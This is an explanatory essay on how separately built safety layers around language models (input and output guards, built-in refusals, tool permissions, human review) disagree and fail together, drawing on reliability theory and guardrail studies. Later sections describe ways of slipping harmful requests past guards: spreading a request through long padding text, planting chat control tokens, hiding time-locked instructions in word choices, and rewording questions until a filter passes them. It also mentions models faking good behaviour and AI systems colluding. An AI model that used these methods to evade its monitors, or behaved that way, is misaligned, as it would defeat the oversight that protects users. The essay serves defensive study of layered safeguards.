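# Gaps between separately built safety layers in AI deployments

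## The safety layers in one deployment and how they come to disagree

Companies that build products on a large language model, an AI system that writes text in response to text, usually add other safety layers rather than rely on the model alone to refuse harmful requests. A safety layer is any component meant to stop harmful use or harmful output, such as a filter on incoming messages or a rule in the software about who may change an order. The model's own trained refusals also count as a safety layer. The layers and the main model, in the order a request passes through them, make up a pipeline.

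Security engineers call this defence in depth and usually compare it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where every slice has holes but few holes run through the whole stack. Anthropic and OpenAI both put such pipelines around their leading models in 2025, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues note in *STACK* (2025). *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) gives the standard argument for the practice, which is that a model's training is a single point of failure, and an attacker who gets past one layer should meet several more. The argument depends on the layers working independently. Often, though, nobody designs the stack as a whole. The model's developer, the cloud provider that rents it out and the company whose name is on the product each build and tune their own layers.

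### One request through six layers

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The pharmacy is invented, but the products described alongside it are real. A customer with ibuprofen in the basket and a repeat prescription for blood-pressure tablets types, "What's the most I can take of these in a day? And please reorder my usual tablets."

The message first reaches the pharmacy's **application rules**. This software has access to the typed text, the customer's account and the order history. It can require a login, send certain questions directly to a pharmacist, and attach a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The pharmacy or its contractor writes these rules and knows better than any other supplier in the chain what a pharmacy assistant should say.

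The **input guard model** comes next. A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that labels a prompt or a response as allowed or not, and the pharmacy probably rents it along with everything else. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, classifiers grade each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from safe to high, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If a prompt is graded above the threshold, the application receives an error. Microsoft trains the classifiers and, for some models, lets the customer company adjust the settings separately for prompts and answers.

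The **main model** receives the system prompt, the order history, earlier turns of the conversation and the new message, some of which the guard may not receive. It can answer, ask a question or decline. Its tendency to decline, called built-in refusal, comes from the developer's training. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) points out that organisations using a model have no control over the principles behind that training, which developers often describe only vaguely. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a range of models on eight attack scenarios, each an attempt to provoke a dangerous action. Refusal rates among the fully tested models ranged from 38% to 100%, and more expensive models did not refuse more often. With only eight scenarios, a single case changes a model's rate by 12.5 points, so the spread matters more than any one model's score.

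The **output guard model** receives the answer, in many products without the question, and can withhold or alter it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock replaces a blocked answer with either a message the customer company wrote in advance or a version with the sensitive details masked. The cloud provider again supplies the classifier, and the pharmacy chooses the settings.

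To reorder the tablets, the model has to call a tool, a function in the pharmacy's software that takes parameters such as a customer number and a quantity. The pharmacy's engineers normally write the **tool permissions**, rules that allow or cancel each call based on the tool's name, the parameters and perhaps the customer's identity. They cannot leave this to the filters on the model. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that those filters check neither the parameters passed to a tool nor the data it returns, and recommends separate checks for each. In the *aiAuthZ* test, a permission gate outside the model stopped all the dangerous calls that the models had failed to refuse.

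The last layer is **human review**. A pharmacist can do more than any of the software, including phoning the customer, but sees only the cases the software forwards and whatever context the screen shows. The pharmacy employs the pharmacist and decides which cases the software forwards.

### Why the layers have different builders

Checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes the filters Google DeepMind developed for its own model. Each check may also keep the customer waiting. McKenzie and colleagues therefore kept every guard model in their test pipeline smaller than the model it guarded, and they expect most real deployments to do the same.

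A small guard model may disagree with its main model because it doesn't understand the subject, even when the two follow the same policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the guard models Anthropic built around its Claude models wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in an easier chemistry test and 26% in a much harder one. Among classifiers equally robust against attack, larger ones generally made fewer of these errors.

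Developers have found cheaper arrangements. Kramár and colleagues use a probe, a very small classifier that works from the internal numbers the main model already computes. The probe settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a full language model. In their tests, this made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design at Anthropic. The company's earlier classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, whereas the new system flagged 0.05%. But a probe needs access to the inside of the main model, which the developer has and an outside supplier of filters lacks unless the model's weights are public, so the pharmacy's rented filter has to work from text.

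Suppliers also build for different purposes. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guard systems, describes "siloed innovation" in which research groups and companies fit their filters to particular attacks, scenarios or proprietary systems. Connecting a model to outside tools adds components with still more owners. *MCP-DPT* (2026) examines systems that make these connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It concludes that no single component controls the whole stack and that existing defences "fail silently at layer boundaries". It bases this on comparing what the defences are designed to cover, and did not measure how often they fail.

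The layers also change at different times. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, with no action by the customer, and advises customers to keep testing. The developer of the main model releases new versions on its own schedule. A pharmacy that tested its assistant thoroughly in March may be running a different filter in June without having changed any code. The pharmacy can also change a layer itself, because further training on company data can weaken a model's refusals. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* lists this problem among the reasons for adding protection outside the model.

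### Misses, false refusals and thresholds

Most guard models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which to block. For a given guard model, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals, in which harmless requests get no answer. Raising it has the opposite effect.

McKenzie and colleagues write the rule for a pipeline with two guards roughly as follows. Let q be the request and r the main model's answer. The input guard gives the request a score a(q) between 0 and 1, and the output guard gives the answer a score b(r). The user receives r only if

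a(q) < s and b(r) < t,

where s and t are the two thresholds; otherwise the user receives nothing. The request q plays no direct part in b(r), so this output guard judges the answer without the question.

Researchers test such pipelines with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a protected system give an answer it is meant to withhold. They report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends on how a study counts successes. McKenzie and colleagues give an attack many tries at each request and record a success if any try works, but they count only answers that a judging model rates maximally harmful. Wang and colleagues separately report how many attacks get past the guard, because the main model may still refuse a prompt that the guard lets through.

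Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, show the trade-off between the two errors in a small pipeline. They placed Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement a developer specifies, around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They ran 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words. In the tiered version, Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more, passed those under 0.3, and checked the model's answers to the rest.

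| Set-up | Harmful-labelled prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Input guard, threshold 0.5 | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiers with output check | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

"Answered" here means only that the software detected no refusal. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unguarded model and found that 34 were harmful.

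Builders normally tune each layer separately, using a test set and a tolerance for false refusals that they pick themselves. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that an early version refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. McKenzie and colleagues allowed a 15% refusal rate on a different set of harmless queries. They call that rate impractically high and chose it to favour the defender. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of missed detections and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Each choice is defensible, and none requires knowing what the neighbouring layers do. A cloud provider that sells one filter to thousands of companies could hardly know what other layers each company uses.

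Users, however, face all the layers at once, so false refusals add up. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari switched on the output check in their tiered pipeline, harmful-labelled answers fell from 47 to 40, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4 to 10. The best threshold was 0.60 when they graded the guard alone and 0.74 when they graded the guard and main model together. They used a somewhat different score for each, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a filter can be more lenient in front of a model that refuses some of the harmful requests itself.

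### Three ways to disagree

An **input mismatch** arises when two layers receive or interpret different versions of the same request. In the pharmacy, the input guard receives "What's the most I can take of these in a day?" but can't tell what "these" refers to. The main model also has the basket and the prescription record, so it interprets "these" as the ibuprofen and replies, "Up to six a day is fine." The output guard receives only that reply, so it can't check whether six a day is safe for the medicine in question, or whether the customer has a condition, such as high blood pressure, that may make ibuprofen unsuitable even at the correct dose.

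Real products allow the same split. On Bedrock, a company can tag the part of a prompt that it wants checked. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* states that the filters do not process anything outside the tags, although the main model reads the whole prompt. AWS offers this to save time and money on text that the company already trusts. The content filters also skip the model's reasoning text, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. Even a single guard model can score a question and its answer very differently. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, Jev gave the question "What is suicide?" a harm score of 0.59, enough for the simple input filter to block it, and gave the answer a score of 0.03.

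A **rule mismatch** occurs when two layers apply different definitions, categories or thresholds for what is forbidden. For example, suppose the pharmacy allows general questions about doses of non-prescription medicines but wants a pharmacist to handle questions about prescription doses. The rented filter has no such rule. Its self-harm category might block a permitted question about "the most I can take", which would be a false refusal. But the filter would pass an answer telling the customer to double their blood-pressure tablets, because the answer contains no hate, sex, violence or talk of self-harm.

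Safety layers from different vendors can use the same words for different settings. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters that grade text by how confident the classifier is that it is harmful. Microsoft's filters grade text by how severe the harm is, and by default they block anything rated "medium" or above. On AWS, a "high" filter strength is strict and blocks even text flagged with low confidence, according to *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A "high" severity threshold on Microsoft's filters would be lenient, because it would let medium-severity text through. An engineer who copied a "high" setting from one service to the other would get nearly the opposite of what they intended.

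Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, reported a problem similar to the pharmacy's on Microsoft's support forum. A vaccine-information assistant could answer "Do they contain poisons?", but the platform's filter blocked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" before the model could correct the claim. One volunteer suggested having the application reword such questions in neutral clinical language before sending them on. That might well stop the refusals, but the filter would then check the reworded question instead of what the patient wrote.

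In a **hand-off mismatch**, one layer's verdict has no effect, or the wrong effect, on the layer or person that should act on it. For example, the pharmacy's output guard might correctly mark an answer "refer to pharmacist" but record this in a field that the chat software never checks, so the customer gets the answer and the pharmacist doesn't hear about it.

Some of these failures follow from documented behaviour. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and returns the ordinary success code, so an application can detect the failure only by checking for an error message in one part of the response. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an optional mode that shows text to the user during the scan, so the filter can flag a sentence after the user has read it. AWS also has a detect mode, intended for trials, in which the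 filter evaluates content but blocks nothing. A filter that blocks the wrong thing can do more harm than one that blocks nothing. Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service*, described a medical assistant that was supposed to recognise signs of self-harm and call a tool in response. Sometimes the model ignored the instruction, and sometimes the run ended incomplete, apparently because the platform's filter, working as intended, had cut it off before the model could call the tool that would have raised the alarm.

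### Why making the layers agree is not enough

Adding a safety layer helps only to the extent that it reduces joint misses, the harmful cases that every layer lets through, so the layers need to err differently. Using one supplier, one rulebook and the same text for every layer would remove many of the pharmacy's problems, but it would also tend to produce layers with the same blind spots. A second filter that misses exactly what the first one misses adds no protection. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) accordingly advises against using a model to guard itself.

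Two of the research teams made opposite choices about whether the output guard should see the user's request. McKenzie and colleagues withheld it, so that a jailbreak that had fooled the input guard would not reach the output guard directly. Cunningham and colleagues began with a similar separation but gave it up, because attackers could get answers that looked harmless without the question. Their replacement guard, which reads the question and answer together, roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious holes. But it was also a larger model, and testers found only two serious holes in it, so it is uncertain how much the added context helped. Both teams had a sound reason for their choice, and whether the separation helps depends on which of these two kinds of attack the pipeline will face.

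## When a second layer helps: the theory of joint failure

The psychologist James Reason published the best-known version of the Swiss cheese model in 2000. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's history and the objections to it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson complained that it assumes the barriers are independent and that their holes line up partly by chance. Reason wrote that no experiment could refute the model and that he had never intended it as a testable scientific theory. The model explains well why accidents need several failures, but it can't be used to calculate how much safety another layer adds.

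People usually estimate the risk that several safety layers will all fail by multiplying the layers' failure rates. Dung and Mai (2026) give an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. But if all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk is 10%, ten times the risk of using the single technique.

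### The joint miss rate of two layers

Most real pairs of layers fall between these extremes. Suppose two layers, A and B, judge the same harmful requests, and a block by either one stops a request. A misses a share p1 of the requests and B misses a share p2. Each layer scores 1 on a request it misses and 0 on a request it catches. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average over all the requests is the joint miss rate.

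The covariance of the two numbers is, by definition, this average minus p1p2. The miss correlation, phi, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A number that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p1p2 + phi × √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, apply this identity to language-model safeguards and measure phi for real ones. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the square root is 0.09. The joint miss rate is then 0.01 when phi is 0, 0.037 when phi is 0.3, and 0.1 when phi is 1. With phi at 0.3, B misses 37% of the harmful requests that A misses, although it misses only 10% of all harmful requests. B is still worth having because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer reduces joint misses whenever it blocks any harmful request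 that the other layer admits.

The same correlation does more damage, relative to the multiplied figure, when the layers are good:

| Each layer misses | Joint misses, phi = 0 | Joint misses, phi = 0.3 | Joint misses, phi = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, a phi of 0.3 makes joint misses about 300 times as common as multiplying the two layers' miss rates would predict. A company that multiplies two excellent test results will therefore underestimate joint misses by a larger factor than one that multiplies two mediocre ones.

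The possible range of phi depends on the layers' miss rates. If A misses 1% of requests and B misses 10%, phi can be no higher than about 0.30, and at that value B catches nothing that A misses. With other miss rates, a second layer with the same phi can be useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed also note that the identity applies only to layers judging the same input side by side. Real pipelines run layers in sequence, and a layer that rewrites a prompt changes the next layer's input.

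### Why separately built layers fail together

Layers from different companies can't be assumed to have a phi near zero. Software engineers once assumed that failures would be independent in multi-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work does not produce independent failures.

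Their model starts from the difficulty of each input. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write which fail on input x. Now pick two programs at random, by teams that have never met. On a particular input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the programs' average failure probabilities gives the squared average. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes independently written programs fail together more often, on average, than multiplication would give.

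Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that are always tossed under the same condition. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin on its own lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Seeing one coin land tails is evidence that the condition favours tails, even though neither coin affects the other.

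The effect can be much larger for safety layers. Suppose two companies with no contact each train a guard model. Nine in ten harmful requests are plainly worded, and each guard misses 2% of those. The rest use obscure slang, and each guard misses 82% of them. Each guard then misses 10% overall, as in the worked example above, but both guards miss the same 6.8% of harmful requests, which gives a phi of 0.64.

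Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects a vote among several programs. They had no data on difficulty, so they chose a distribution they thought plausible, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and a few cause up to a tenth of programs to fail. Under that distribution, five programs voting together were about a hundred times more reliable than one, compared with more than a hundred thousand times if failures were independent. To get failures below one in a billion, a builder would need seventeen programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent.

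The theorem concerns the average over all the programs that teams might have written. A particular pair can do better, and may even fail on entirely different inputs. Someone who already has two guard models can't work out their correlation from the theorem and has to test them together.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a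 million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

One California program failed 97 times, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of the same inputs. The Virginia program would therefore have caught almost none of the California program's errors, even though the correlation between their failures (phi) is only about 0.2. Phi is low because the Virginia program failed 2,297 times in all.

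Some of the shared errors were mathematical. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmers worked separately but still found the same parts of the problem hard.

The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every application. Supporters of multi-version programming still attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, in the experiment's data, groups of three programs deciding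 by majority were on average ten times more reliable than single programs, although some groups were considerably worse than some single programs. The average improvement was smaller than independence would imply, and it was a poor guide to the reliability of any one system.

### Making the errors differ on purpose

If separate teams find the same inputs hard, a builder can try to change which inputs each team finds hard. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller in which the teams must use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's equation then becomes the covariance between the two functions. This covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two layers can then fail together less often than independent layers would.

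Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this to network intrusion detection and distinguish three levels of effort. The first is to keep the development teams apart, which at best makes the layers' failures independent and in practice usually falls short of that. The second is to force the teams to work differently, without knowing what effect this will have. The third and most ambitious is to make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. A company choosing two detectors should therefore not simply buy the two with the highest scores, since a weaker detector that misses different attacks may make a better partner.

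The argument so far has assumed that harmful requests arrive in fixed proportions. That is reasonable for radar echoes, but attackers choose what they send. In the example of the two guard models, slang made up a tenth of the harmful requests, and the pair missed 6.8% of the total. An attacker who notices that slang works will send only slang, and the pair will then miss 67%. The two guards' errors are independent within the slang requests, so phi falls from 0.64 to zero even though the miss rate is about ten times as high. The company could not have predicted this from the miss rate or phi in its original test.

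Layers tailored to different types of attack can withstand an attacker who switches types. Suppose guard A misses 2% of harmful requests in slang and 18% of those in chemical jargon, while guard B misses 18% of the slang and 2% of the jargon. If their errors are independent within each type, the pair misses 0.36% of each, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. A buyer needs miss rates for each type of attack to find such pairs, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that published tests of detectors often gave only overall averages.

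They also show that the value of duplication depends on the method of attack. Their example is the thirteen root name servers that direct traffic on the internet. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server faces thirteen times the work. But if all the servers share a software defect, an attacker who discovers it can enter all thirteen with little more effort than entering one.

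Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the right tool even against a deliberate attacker, because the defender is still uncertain about which attack will come next. They are answering some security engineers who object to using probabilities at all in this setting. Their argument seems correct, but the defender's estimate holds only until attackers change their habits. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that nobody can predict from tests of separate layers how well an attack designed for the whole pipeline will do.

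### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Most of the techniques they examine are ways of training or building the main model, so they concern what lies behind built-in refusal more than filters. For each of seven techniques they ask whether it would be at risk under seven conditions, which they call failure modes:

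- developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
- judging whether a task was done well turns out to be about as hard as doing it;
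- training in good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Their main table contains the following counts.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
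| Debate | Two models argue and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and training builds their combined skill into a stronger one | 2 |

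The first three techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today, but they share five failure modes, so stacking them would add less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only failure mode they share in the table is dangerous generalisation from training, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining the two, but note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

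An analysis like this can be done before the systems exist, when a test like Knight and Leveson's is impossible. It can identify possible common causes, much as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function does, and suggest which combinations are worth testing. It can't supply a value for phi, because that would require knowing how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it. A mark in the table means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. Techniques with the same mark might still fail on different occasions, and the table may omit an eighth weakness shared by techniques with different marks.

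The counts are also sensitive to individual judgements. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table counts neither against it. Counting both would raise its total from two to four and weaken the case for calling it one of the two most promising techniques in theory. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory and expect experiments to revise it.

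### Which disagreements help

The joint-miss formula holds only if both layers judge the request that the main model will act on, and a block by either layer stops that request. Differences in the layers' errors are useful only under these conditions, so a pipeline that relies on such differences can be harmed by them when either condition fails.

A hand-off mismatch breaks the condition that a block must stop the request. Suppose again that A and B each miss 10% of harmful requests, independently, but that the software ignores half of B's verdicts. B's effective miss rate is now 55%, the 10% it misses plus half of the 90% it catches. Joint misses rise from 1% to 5.5%, a larger increase than a phi of 0.3 causes. If the software never acts on B's verdicts, joint misses are 10%, the same as with A alone, however different B's errors are from A's.

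An input mismatch raises B's miss rate, and B's own tests may not reveal the increase. B might miss 10% of harmful requests when it receives the full text, but nearly all of them when it doesn't receive the harmful part. The pharmacy's output guard had this problem. Giving layers different inputs can still be sensible, as in McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline, but only if the guard still receives enough to recognise the harm.

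Mismatched rules have more mixed effects. Suppose half of all harmful requests concern weapons and half concern self-harm. Guard A's rules cover only weapons and guard B's cover only self-harm, and each guard misses 10% of the harmful requests on its own subject and all of those on the other. Each then misses 55% overall, and their errors are strongly negatively correlated, with a phi of about -0.82. Yet the pair still misses 10% of harmful requests, because only one guard has a relevant rule for each request. Two guards that each covered both subjects, with independent 10% miss rates, would miss only 1%. Splitting the subjects is better than leaving one uncovered, but neither guard backs up the other. A strongly negative phi therefore doesn't prove that a stack is good, and the joint miss rate is a better measure.

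For harmless requests, it is instead better for the layers to make the same errors, because false refusals add up across layers. Two guards that each refuse 2% of harmless requests will together refuse 2% if they refuse the same ones, and nearly 4% if their errors are independent. Builders would like layers that miss different attacks but make the same false refusals. They can seldom choose the two separately, because a guard that recognises harm in an unusual way will probably have unusual false alarms as well.

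### Filters weaker than the model they protect

A guard can also receive the same text as the main model and still be unable to work out what it means. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that in some cases no fast filter can close this gap.

Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts. For any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter may learn beforehand by sending the model test prompts, but it lacks full access to the model's internal workings when in use.

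The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Here, opening the message takes a long series of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. The sender can make the puzzle quickly by using a shortcut that depends on two secret prime numbers. The attacker encodes a locked instruction in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The main model has time to recover and open the instruction, and then follows it. A filter limited to much less time can't distinguish the prompt from ordinary text, so if it lets innocent prompts through, it has to let this one through too.

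Adding more fast filters would not help, because several filters together amount to one larger filter, and the theorem still applies as long as their combined running time stays well below the model's. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these prompts are about as hard as possible for every filter, whoever built it.

The result has several assumptions, and some matter more than others:

- **The filter is much faster than the model.** This is realistic, because companies use small guards to save money. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as capable as the model would itself need aligning, and could simply replace it.
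- **The filter lacks the model's internals.** That describes rented text filters well. The probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use do read internal signals and so fall outside the theorem, although this doesn't prove that they would succeed.
- **Time-lock puzzles are secure.** Cryptographers have good candidates but, as with most cryptography, no unconditional proof.
- **The model decodes and obeys hidden messages.** The proof constructs a model that does this, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived.

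The last assumption limits the practical conclusion most. The theorem rules out a method of filtering prompts that would be safe for every possible model. It leaves open whether a given filter works well with a given commercial model, which was not built to solve such puzzles. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. This precedent is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not show how likely it is. They also prove versions of the theorem that cover slower and more powerful filters, but only if the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key for the attacker to use.

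A filter on answers has a better chance than a prompt filter in the main theorem's setting, because a model that follows a hidden instruction may still write its answer in plain language. If it does, a second layer that checks answers would catch what every prompt filter missed. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result against output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. This result requires answers whose harm is itself hidden, as judged by a standard that neither the filter nor the model has access to. A business plan that quietly excludes certain customers fits this description better than an openly dangerous recipe. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

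Ordinary models can't solve time-lock puzzles unaided, but they can read many disguised texts that a small guard model can't. Experimenters have tested this smaller gap directly.

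## Experiments in which the filter and the model read different things

In an input mismatch, the guard judges one version of a request and the main model acts on another. When a user sends x, the guard reads g(x) and the main model reads m(x). For the guard to work, g(x) must contain enough for it to recognise the harm whenever m(x) is harmful. The two versions must agree on everything that could change the verdict, but they can differ in other details, such as the page numbers of an uploaded document. Tests on short, plainly worded prompts rarely reveal a mismatch because the two versions of those prompts are practically the same.

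### Older cases: network monitors and antivirus scanners

Security engineers met this problem long before language models. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) examined network intrusion detection systems, which inspect copies of the data packets crossing a network and raise an alarm when the packets together match a known attack pattern. Such a monitor has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet, often without enough information. For example, a computer that has run out of memory discards packets that the monitor counts as accepted. An attacker can send packets that the monitor accepts but the computer rejects, so that the extra data breaks up the pattern that would have triggered the alarm. An attacker can also hide part of the attack in packets that the computer accepts but the monitor rejects.

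Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular monitoring products. They chose a well-known attack on web servers that all four detected in its plain form, and sent many variations of it to a real computer on a test network. That computer was the control, and the researchers used its record of what had arrived to determine whether a monitor should have raised the alarm. When a monitor raised no alarm, they restarted it, repeated the trial and sent the plain attack again to check that the monitor still worked. All four products were vulnerable to both kinds of error and to attacks that overloaded them.

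Antivirus scanners have the same difficulty with files, because a scanner has to work out a file's type and layout before it can look for a virus. Jana and Shmatikov tested 36 scanners with five simple viruses in their 2012 paper, *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*. They left the virus intact and changed only the data that describes the file's type and structure. An exploit counted only if the scanner detected the virus in the original file but missed it in the altered one, and a program that normally handles such files could still use the altered file. They found 45 exploits, and every scanner was vulnerable to some of them.

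The scanners did not all fail on the same files. One exploit got past 35 of the 36 scanners, but others got past only one. Running several scanners would therefore have stopped many of the altered files, though scanning would have been much slower. However, Jana and Shmatikov warn that an attacker can combine several exploits in one file.

Writing a more accurate scanner is hard because it would have to copy the behaviour of every program that might open the file, in every version, including the bugs. It also couldn't simply reject irregular files, because up to 68% of the Windows program files then in circulation departed from the official format.

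### Guards that read long prompts in pieces

Language models read text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, often parts of words. Many small guard models take at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000. To check a prompt of that length, such a guard has to cut it into about 780 pieces and score each one separately. The system usually blocks the prompt if any piece scores above a set threshold.

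In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that spreads the words of a harmful request through a long harmless text so that no piece looks suspicious. They tried it on four guards: a detector from Protect AI, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and a toxicity classifier from IBM. They kept only the prompts each guard had caught at normal length (890 to 1,510 per guard), so any misses came from the lengthening. When the harmless text came from *Pride and Prejudice*, the Protect AI detector missed 92.3% of the prompts and the other three missed all of them.

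The Protect AI detector's performance depended heavily on the surrounding text. It had caught every prompt when the padding was meaningless repetition. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap, a common precaution against splitting text at a boundary, gave only limited protection. For the larger Prompt Guard, overlap cut the miss rate from 60.5% to 49.5% when the words of the request stayed in small clusters. When the attack scattered the words further, the miss rate was above 99% even with overlap.

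These figures describe guards tested alone, and a prompt that gets past the guard still has to get an answer from the main model. Zhou and colleagues gave 200 of the successful prompts to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which recognised the hidden request in every case, confirming that a main model can read what the guard missed. But they counted a refusal as recognition if it referred to the request, so the model may well have refused many of these prompts. Their evidence of compliance is six examples from two models with weak safety training, and one of those replies discusses copyright law instead of answering. Answering some of the test prompts, such as a request for homework answers, would also do little harm. The study is strong evidence that these guards miss requests the main model can read, but it offers only weak evidence of how often a well-trained main model would act on them.

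### Control markers and the division into tokens

Chat software wraps each message in control tokens, markers that show where a turn begins and who is speaking. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBreak*, studied an attack that plants such markers inside a user's message, so that the main model misreads the structure of the conversation and the guard fails to recognise sensitive words. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful only if the prompt passed the guard and the main model then gave a harmful answer.

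In one experiment, three guards (LlamaGuard, PromptGuard and ShieldGemma) each screened prompts for four open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. The guards initially flagged 58% to 80% of the attack prompts, but only 15% to 38% once the attack also used markers to break up the sensitive words. With the markers, the attack obtained harmful answers to 41% to 60% of the requests, depending on the guard, averaged over the four models. When asked directly with no guard, the same models answered 28%.

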